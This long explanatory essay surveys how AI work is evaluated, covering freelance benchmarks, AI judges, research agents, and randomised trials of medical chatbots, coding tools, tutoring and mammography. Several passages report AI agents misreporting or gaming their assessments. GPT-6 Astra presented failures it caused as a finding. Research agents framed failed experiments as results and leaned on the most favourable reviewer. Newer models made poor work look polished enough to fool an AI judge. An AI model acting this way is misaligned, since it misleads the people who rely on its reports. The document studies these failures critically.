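Programmers can run tests, but most paid work has no automated grader. In the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects built by Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, people judge everything the AI produces. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark's 240 projects come from professionals on the freelance site Upwork and include 3D models, architectural plans, animation, audio and data analysis. The average project took a person 28.9 hours and cost $633, while the medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

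The agent gets the client's written brief and the same files the freelancer had. Three reviewers then each compare its work with what the freelancer delivered and judge whether it meets the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it. The majority decides whether the project passes, and the share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*.

Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between reviewers, but this doesn't show that they agree about which few projects succeeded. Almost all the projects failed, so even two reviewers who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time.

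In *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, Jones (2025) reported for the news site Semafor that the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5% when the benchmark came out in October 2025. Scale Labs found that 45.6% of the failures were poor-quality work, sometimes like a child's, and 35.7% were incomplete, such as a video that stopped partway through. Agents did better at sound effects, logos, reports and finding data.

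Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gave scores for three newer models. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% (15 of 240 projects), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% (20) and Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8% (38), up from six projects for the best agent at launch. The five-project gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could easily be chance, but Fable 5's lead is too large for that.

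Better models account for only part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%, because the new agents also had larger budgets and more support. The first agents could spend up to $30 on each project, while the new ones could spend up to $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The new agents also had a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs. Another AI agent, called a critic, inspected their work and sent it back for changes until it approved the work or the budget ran out. An employer choosing an agent today would still want the test to include all of this.

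The projects leave out work that involves talking to the client, so the rate may not apply to jobs like customer service. The Center for AI Safety found that success didn't fall as projects got longer, so a project's length isn't a good guide to how hard it is for AI. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and coding jobs that would take a person hours, but they couldn't reliably transcribe music.

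### An AI judge that ranked well and counted badly

Paying experts to inspect hundreds of 3D models and videos is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge, an agent that opened the AI's work and the freelancer's in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers calibrated the judge on four older models, setting its threshold so that it accepted about the same share of projects as people had, which was 3.3% overall. They then used it on two newer models.

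| | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

For GPT-5.5, the judge accepted about 43 projects, while people accepted 15. Even if the judge's acceptances included all 15 real successes, the other 28 or so, about 65%, were false passes. For Opus 4.8, at least 56% of the judge's acceptances were false passes.

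The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as humans did, with a correlation of 0.90. That figure comes from only a handful of models, and the large difference between old and new ones makes much of the ranking easy. The Center for AI Safety considers the judge useful for tracking relative progress but not for measuring how much work AI can do.

The paper attributes the failure to the difficulty of inspecting the work. A good inspection means opening each file in the right program and using that program competently, which today's agents are still bad at. One project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a good-looking picture, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A person who opened the model would have noticed this immediately, but a judge that can't use the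 software has to rely on the picture.

This explains why the judge makes mistakes, but it doesn't fully explain why the mistakes got so much worse with newer models. The older models' work may have been bad enough that it also looked bad. If so, appearance was a fair guide to quality when the researchers set the threshold, but not after models learned to make poor work look professional. This would be an extremal failure of the kind Manheim and Garrabrant describe. The newer agents also revised their work until another AI, the critic, approved it, which may have added to the problem. If the critic and the judge miss the same faults, these revisions would remove the faults the judge can detect and leave the others. The Center for AI Safety didn't test either explanation, but it could check the second by running the judge on work the same models did without a critic.

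### How far graders agree

*GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, also has an AI judge, and this judge's reported results look better. People with at least four years' experience in the job wrote the tasks, which cover 44 occupations in nine sectors of the economy, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. Experts compare two or more pieces of work without knowing which a person produced. *GDPval* (2025) reports that each comparison takes them over an hour on average for the 220 tasks that OpenAI has published. On those tasks, the AI judge agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 71%.

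A five-point difference in agreement doesn't show how wrong the final score could be. Suppose a judge picks a winner in 100 comparisons and disagrees with the experts on 34. If it wrongly favours the AI 17 times and the person 17 times, the AI's win rate is correct. If all 34 mistakes favour the AI, the AI's win rate is 34 points too high. The judge agrees with the experts 66% of the time in both cases. A buyer therefore needs to know which side a judge's mistakes favour, and whether that bias grows with newer models, as it did on the Remote Labor Index. OpenAI says that its judge is not a full substitute for experts.

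AI judges sometimes get the overall result right. Gary King and Steven Worthington at Harvard compared 134 human reviews of academic papers with reviews of the same papers by a Claude Opus model. The judge, GPT-5.5, preferred the AI's review every time, according to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*. Three former journal editors who looked at ten of the pairs preferred the AI's review 87% of the time. The AI judge agreed with the editors about which side was better overall, but it exaggerated the AI's lead if the ten pairs are typical.

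Two benchmarks can also disagree when both use human graders. In the autumn of 2025, experts on GDPval judged that Claude Opus 4.1 came close to matching human professionals in nearly every sector. About a month later, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index scored 2.5%. Both benchmarks had people compare AI work with a professional's, but the assignments were very different. As Transformer points out, GDPval's tasks give the model everything it needs, and models did less well in occupations where people have to infer what isn't stated or build relationships over time. A typical Remote Labor Index project takes days of work and can require several kinds of file that have to match, such as views of the same house from different angles.

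### Two models with the same index score

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, which it is especially well placed to judge. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, data-centre research and planning experiments. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get, but only one attempt and no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI then marked the results against a list of what it would expect from an employee.

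Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this still counts as failing, because Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing, which would have left anyone who relied on the report worse off than with no report.

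Partial marks like these can be far higher than the share of work anyone could use. If a task has ten essential requirements and a model has a 65% chance of meeting each one independently, it will meet all ten about 1% of the time. In practice the figure would be higher, because a model that understands a task tends to get many things right at once. But the difference in scoring is one reason a model can score 65% on Epoch AI's tasks when the best agent on the Remote Labor Index, which gives no credit for half-finished work, scores 15.8%.

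Selection also makes the set of tasks harder. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing such tasks makes sense for tracking progress on what remains, but the average then understates how much of Epoch AI's work the models can do.

In November Epoch AI tested six newer models, and again none met its standard for employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The two leading models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. But on Epoch AI's own work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher.

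The October models show the opposite pattern. GPT-6 Astra scored 169 on the index and Fable 5.1 scored 166, but they did equally well on the office tasks. Each model attempted only 11 tasks, once each, so some of the 17-point gap in November may be luck. If a model's marks typically vary by 20 points from one task to the next, the difference between two 11-task averages has a standard error of about 8.5 points. A 17-point gap would be twice that, which suggests a real difference but leaves it far from certain.

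OpenAI's own tests were more favourable to the new Astra than Epoch AI's hand marking, which gave both versions 65%. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the new model scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor on GDPval v2, OpenAI's internal successor to GDPval. It also beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional assignments, although Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113.

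Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, describe a benchmark of 206 professional tasks. They chose fields where they expect AI to matter most, such as chip design, law and biology, and criticise GDPval for choosing occupations by their share of the economy. GPT-6.2 Astra also ranks first overall on this benchmark, but it does badly at software engineering. Benchmarks of "real work" can therefore test quite different things and have different winners, so a software company and a law firm should probably not rely on the same one.

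In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi suggests that Astra's scores and usefulness differ because it is very good at producing work that AI graders score highly. He quotes Every, a company with a staff of 30, where nobody who tried the model on their usual work went back to it. He also quotes several people who were delighted with it for hard mathematics. These are anecdotes, and Astra might do badly at ordinary office work for other reasons, such as misreading what people want. If thezvi is right, Astra's lead should be smaller when people grade the work than when an AI grades the same work.

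### Research papers and the people who know the question

Academic research is harder to judge than office work because even experts disagree about it. One common way to test AI systems that do research is to submit their papers to a conference without telling the reviewers who wrote them. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is weak evidence. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. Generating papers is also cheap. If a poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a company that submits ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted, and it needn't mention any rejections.

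Kirgis and colleagues therefore ran what they call a *shadow evaluation*, in which researchers grade an agent's work on a question they have already spent months studying. They took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, and had the original researchers grade the results. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, and additional computing power for experiments. The agents couldn't look up the answers because the papers were unpublished.

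The researchers rejected both papers, giving one a score of 2 out of 6 and the other a 1. They were impressed by the engineering. The agents had read widely, repaired broken computing environments and run hundreds of experiments without help. The agents' first ideas were also close to the researchers' own. But the agents tested those ideas on small or artificial data sets, dropped them when the results were poor, and presented the failures as findings. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. The other had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

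These agents would have scored very well on a benchmark that tested only the engineering. Companies already use such benchmarks to argue that AI will soon do its own research.

The agents also had AI reviewers. Their own reviewing assistant never recommended acceptance, and its final reviews raised many of the same objections as the human researchers. But it listed serious flaws among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. One outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports. Relying on the most favorable of several graders tends to overstate the quality of the work, because the highest score is often high partly by error.

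Kirgis and colleagues point out that their results don't show that the stricter AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, because both papers were bad. A reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well. A proper test would also include good papers.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They also published the reviews so that others can check them. Researchers might judge anyone harshly who spent six days on a problem that had taken them months, so a fairer comparison would have included a paper by another human team on the same question, graded in the same way.

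Other studies of AI systems that do research rely on AI reviewers alone. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that chose its own questions and wrote five papers. AI reviewers rated the papers favourable or borderline for a workshop, which has a lower bar than a main conference, but scored them low on novelty. Nobody had compared those reviewers' verdicts with human decisions. On the Remote Labor Index, even an AI judge that researchers had calibrated against people accepted more than twice as much work as people did. An expert could therefore easily reject a paper that uncalibrated AI reviewers rated borderline.

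## Randomised trials of people using AI

Maintainers can judge a patch without watching anyone use it, but advice is harder to judge that way because it helps only if someone understands it and acts on it. Researchers use randomised trials to test whether having an AI system makes people do better. They randomly assign some people, or some tasks, to have the system and others to go without, then compare the results.

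Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI differ from people who don't. Suppose a company notices that programmers with an AI tool finish more work than their colleagues. The tool may have helped, or the best programmers may have been the first to try it. If the company flips a coin to decide whether each programmer gets the tool, the best programmers will be split about evenly between the two groups, and a difference too large for chance must come from having the tool. That difference includes effects that a test of the tool alone would miss, such as the time people spend correcting its mistakes.

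Random assignment doesn't improve the measurement. If the broadband company ran a trial and counted closed tickets, it would reliably learn whether the agent closes more tickets, but not whether customers' broadband works.

### Medical advice from a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine themselves in up to two of ten medical scenarios. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

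The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, who could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers.

When the models got the full text of the scenarios and answered alone, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%.

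The paper's abstract describes both results as no better than the control group's, which understates how much worse the participants with AI did at naming conditions. The control group named a relevant condition in 47% of cases, according to heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*, and its odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the participants with AI, a statistically significant difference. The groups did not differ significantly on the level of care.

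The scoring may exaggerate the gap between the models alone and the people using them. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, which favours answers that name more conditions, and participants named only 1.33 on average. The scoring for level of care doesn't have this problem, because each answer was a single option, and the gap is much smaller there. The comparison with the control group is also fairer, because both groups were people answering the same questions.

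### Where the answers were lost

The researchers also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows roughly where the answers disappeared.

| A relevant condition appears in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer when working alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

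Averaged over the three models, about 95 correct answers in every 100 became 69 in conversation and fewer than 35 in the final answer.

The first loss happened partly because participants didn't tell the models enough. Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen conversations and found that in 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to suggest. A doctor would normally ask for the missing details, since patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

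The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The second loss happened after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants then named, 38.7% were correct. Participants would have done almost as well by picking at random from the models' suggestions, so they had little ability to tell good suggestions from bad ones.

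### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Developers often support medical claims with scores on MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Bean and colleagues tested the three models on 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models mostly scored above the 60% pass mark, but their scores on a condition were a poor guide to how well participants did on the matching scenario. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while participants using it scored under 20%. An exam question supplies the relevant facts and a short list of possible answers, so it doesn't test either of the steps where information was lost in the trial.

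Simulated patients did much better than the human participants, although having to hold a conversation should make them more realistic. The researchers told GPT-4o to play a patient without medical knowledge and consult each of the three models, for 300 conversations in all. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right level of care in 57.3%. They also behaved too consistently, since in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one.

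The simulation also did not identify which scenarios people would find hard. When GPT-4o's simulated patients scored 30 points higher on one scenario than on another for the level of care, its human users scored only about 10 points higher. For naming conditions, the simulated and human scores were unrelated.

The human participants were also playing a part. They were not ill, and the researchers paid them £2.25 each. Someone with a frightening headache might describe it more carefully than they did, or might panic and describe it less clearly. The scenarios covered common conditions, which people may recognise without help, so AI could be more useful for rare ones.

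### Trials with newer models

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the three models they tested are now out of date. No published trial seems to have directly tested whether the gap has closed.

The closest match is Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, which compares people using the Chinese model DeepSeek with people using a search engine, with the model alone, and with doctors. The trial enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025, but its results do not appear to have been published.

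Newer systems have done badly in some tests without human users. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. The service recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. For example, in some cases of impending respiratory failure, it advised getting checked within 24 to 48 hours. The test used prepared text, and ordinary users might describe the same emergency differently and get better or worse advice.

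*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) was a larger trial, run in Google's health app and offered to 5,960 adults in the United States. Participants got either a chatbot with minimal instructions or one of two agents designed to prepare them for a doctor's appointment. Independent clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to the patient than the chatbot's, and about as safe. Participants who used the agents also said more often that they felt prepared.

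These results are encouraging, but they are all ratings, and participants gave theirs immediately after the conversation. The trial did not measure whether the appointments went better. The control group also had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either kind of AI is better than none.

People can value advice without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), researchers entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. Participants preferred the AI's advice to the human advice, but neither kind changed how they split the money. With about 150 people in each group, the trial could have missed a small effect. There is also no correct amount to donate, so the trial doesn't show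 whether the advice was good.

### Better medical notes, but no clear gain for patients

One trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, followed real patients at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi in 2025. It tested an assistant, built on GPT-4o, that read what the clinician typed into the patient's record and suggested diagnoses and treatments. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, to work with or without the assistant, and analysed the results for 9,347 patients.

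An expert panel reviewed the records of 2,000 visits. With the assistant, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis, an appropriate treatment plan and a comprehensive note were each about 1.7 times as high as without it. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

The raw failure rate was slightly lower in the control group, but the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while another had 90 and 585. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the assistant reduced the odds of failure by 23%. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase, so the trial does not demonstrate a benefit, though a modest one remains possible.

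Clinicians often didn't fully follow good advice. The experts examined 1,000 cases in which the assistant gave its most serious warning, and judged its advice to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 28.4%.

The better records could also overstate the improvement in care. The assistant responds to what clinicians write, so they have a reason to write fuller notes, which may describe the same treatment. Agweyu and colleagues, however, see the results as strong evidence of better care as well as better notes. They suggest that the 14-day follow-up may have been too short for the benefits to appear, and that the clinics' high standards left less room for improvement.

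### Developers who felt faster

Before its review of AI-written patches, METR ran a trial of whether AI tools help programmers, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects were mature and had about 1.1 million lines of code each.

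The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and earned $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, although they didn't have to use AI.

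The researchers defined the effect of AI as

average time with AI allowed / average time with AI disallowed − 1

so that −50% would mean AI halved the time.

| | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The confidence interval for the measured slowdown runs from +2% to +39%, so its size is uncertain. The simple ratio of average times gives +34%, but the researchers adjusted it because the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts.

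The developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they were not generally bad at estimating. But they were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down, even after hours of using it. They also reported their own working times, knowing when they had used AI. Since they believed that AI saved time, any resulting bias should have made work with AI look faster, not slower.

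A trial with a different measure could have reached the opposite conclusion. The developers produced 47% more lines of code per forecast hour of work on tasks with AI. Earlier field studies that measured lines of code or the number of submitted changes had found gains of 14% to 51%. AI can raise those counts without getting more work done, for instance by writing longer code that does the same thing. The type of task also matters. In an earlier experiment, programmers built a basic web server 56% faster with AI, but a small, self-contained exercise is more like a benchmark task than a change to a million lines of old code.

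Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: the developers expected too much of AI, they knew their projects so well that it had little to add, the projects were large and complex, the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them, and its output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence for the slowdown, because it comes from small subgroups and interviews. If the explanations are right, AI could still have saved a lot of time on new projects or unfamiliar code.

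### When people refuse to work without AI

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It had data from 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time tasks took by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. The confidence intervals for the change in time, −38% to +9% for the returning developers and −15% to +9% for the new ones, both include zero.

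METR thinks AI probably saved these developers more time than the estimates suggest. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

Randomisation makes the comparison fair only for the tasks that people submit. Suppose AI halves the time for four of every ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other six. AI would save 20% of the time overall, but a trial would measure no saving if developers kept those four tasks out of it.

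*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, tried to fill in the missing tasks and developers and calculated a 20% speed-up. Its author deliberately chose assumptions that favour a large effect and does not present 20% as a best guess.

METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more developers from taking part. Some developers didn't finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

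The first trial may have had a milder version of the same fault. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls withholding important or daunting tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. He also withheld large, open-ended new work, where he thought AI might have helped more. If others did the same, the 19% slowdown applies to the tasks they submitted but overstates the slowdown across all their work.

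METR has considered several changes. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to follow the rules. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but the tasks would no longer be their own work. Assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none would also prevent this selection, but would put off even more of those who rely on AI. In May, METR (2026) also published a survey on AI use. It described surveys as a useful complement to other evidence, but flawed because people struggle with complicated questions about quantities. The developers in the first trial, for example, misjudged the effect of AI by 39 percentage points.

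### Good practice grades, worse exam grades

AI can also improve the work people do with it while leaving them less able to work without it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand pupils at a secondary school in Turkey (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). The trial took up four 90-minute mathematics sessions in about 50 classes in the autumn of 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

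One group of pupils practised with textbooks and notes. A second also had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had GPT Tutor, which had extra instructions designed to protect learning. Both tools used GPT-4. All the pupils later took an exam without AI.

| Compared with pupils who never had AI | Practice grades | Exam grades |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
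| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | harm largely avoided |

Bastani and colleagues found that pupils used GPT Base as a crutch during practice. The pupils' practice grades measured what they could do with the chatbot, a reasonable goal for someone who only needed the answers. A head teacher who wanted pupils to learn but looked only at practice grades would have preferred GPT Base to textbooks alone.

The practice grades ranked the two chatbots correctly but overstated how much GPT Tutor helped. Pupils who used it more than doubled their practice grades, but its main benefit in the exam was avoiding most of the harm GPT Base did. Because instructions alone could make such a difference, schools may not have to choose between banning chatbots and accepting worse exam results. However, the trial covers only one school and a few weeks of work, and an exam at the end of it can't show what pupils will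 remember a year later.

### Cancers found and cancers missed

In breast screening, a score and a later outcome moved in the same direction. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) compared this routine with a system in which AI sorted the images by whether they needed one reader or two, and helped the readers spot suspicious areas. The trial assigned 53,043 women to the AI system and 52,872 to the usual routine, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

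AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that screening with AI detected 29% more cancers without more false alarms and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. Detecting more cancers is not always a benefit, because some tumours grow too slowly to ever cause harm, and finding them leads to unnecessary treatment.

A better check is the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years if there is no next one. If AI finds dangerous tumours that radiologists would have missed, fewer should turn up later. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 cases against 93.

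The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could be due to chance. The trial's main aim was to show that AI was not much worse, with "much worse" defined in advance as a rate more than 20% higher. The upper limit of 18% narrowly meets that test. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more worrying kinds, such as invasive ones (75 against 89), though these counts are small too.

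Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Together with the interval cancer counts, these percentages imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without it. That is roughly 80 more detections but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra tumours probably would not have appeared between screenings. Some would have been found at the next screening, so AI found them earlier, and some might never have caused harm. Sensitivity doesn't distinguish these cases, because it rises with every extra detection, whether or not the tumour was dangerous.

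Detection and outcomes therefore agree, but only loosely. This agreement is enough to support using AI to reduce radiologists' workload, because that requires only that women do no worse. Interval cancers are only a proxy for deaths, so showing that AI saves lives would require counting deaths, which takes far longer.

### Slow, narrow and soon out of date

The MASAI trial enrolled its first women in April 2021, and its main result appeared in January 2026. The trial used Transpara 1.7.0 (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*), and a hospital buying a newer version has to assume that it works at least as well. Chatbots change much faster than screening software, and Bean and colleagues' data were already 16 months old at publication.

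Trials that measure rare outcomes have to be large as well as slow. In the Kenyan trial, 31 of 9,347 patients died or went to hospital (about 3.3 in every 1,000). A trial would need roughly 200,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction from that rate, even before accounting for patients who share a clinician. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations that also put the number needed above 100,000, and they decided not to extend their trial. Researchers therefore often measure outcomes that are more common or quicker to observe, though these may matter less to patients.

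People in a trial can also influence each other. The Kenyan clinicians worked in shared clinics, so those without AI could have picked up ideas from colleagues who had it, making the two groups more alike. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a trial of a medical chatbot for patients with 179 physicians and about 17,700 visits, can detect this. The researchers first chose at random which physicians would see any patients with the chatbot, and then which of those physicians' patients would get it. Among patients without the chatbot, they can compare those whose physician also saw chatbot users with those whose physician saw none. Any difference between these groups must come from the physician's exposure to the chatbot through other patients.

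Whether an old result still applies depends on what caused it. A participant in METR's first trial warned in 2025 that citing the slowdown three months later would be a mistake, because newer models needed much less guidance. In education, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools many studies, found no significant difference between model versions, even though ChatGPT-4 is better at reasoning than ChatGPT-3.5. The studies may have been too few to reveal a difference, and both versions are old. In the medical-advice trial, the models could already name a relevant condition 95% of the time, so more medical knowledge could have added little. A newer model would have to get users to mention the symptoms they leave out and make clear which of its suggestions to take seriously, and only another trial with people can show whether it does.

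## Records of AI systems in everyday use

Many AI systems go into use without a trial, but their use leaves records. A hospital's database holds the risk scores that a warning system gave patients and what later happened to them. A social network stores what it showed people and what they clicked. Researchers call evidence from such records *observational* because they study what happened without deciding who would get the system. This evidence can cover hundreds of thousands of real cases, but it is weaker than a trial at showing what caused an outcome.

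### A sepsis alert that followed the doctors

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. It contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software stores patient records at many American hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model. Every 15 minutes or so, the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and it alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital sets. The alerts are meant to help staff treat sepsis sooner.

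Epic reported an *AUC* of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores separate patients who develop sepsis from patients who don't. If someone picks one patient at random from each group, then

AUC = probability that the sepsis patient has the higher score + half the probability of a tie

A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and coin tossing has an AUC of 0.5. Suppose three patients with sepsis score 9, 6 and 2, and four without it score 7, 3, 1 and 1. Matching each patient who has sepsis to each one who doesn't gives 12 pairs. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in nine of them, so the AUC is 9/12, or 0.75.

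Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the stored scores of Epic's sepsis model with later diagnoses for 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. They found an AUC of 0.63. Michigan Medicine used a threshold of 6, within the range Epic suggested.

| | Hospital stays |
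|---|---|
| Patient had sepsis | 2,552 |
| Patient had sepsis and the model gave an alert | 843 |
| Same, and staff had not given antibiotics in time | 183 |
| Model gave an alert, with or without sepsis | 6,971 |

The sepsis model missed 67% of sepsis cases, although it gave alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. About 12% of the alerts were correct, and many of those came when staff were already treating the patient. Only about one alert in 38 identified a patient with sepsis whom staff had not treated in time.

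Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to how Epic built the model, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would notice and when. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition of sepsis with little clinical meaning.

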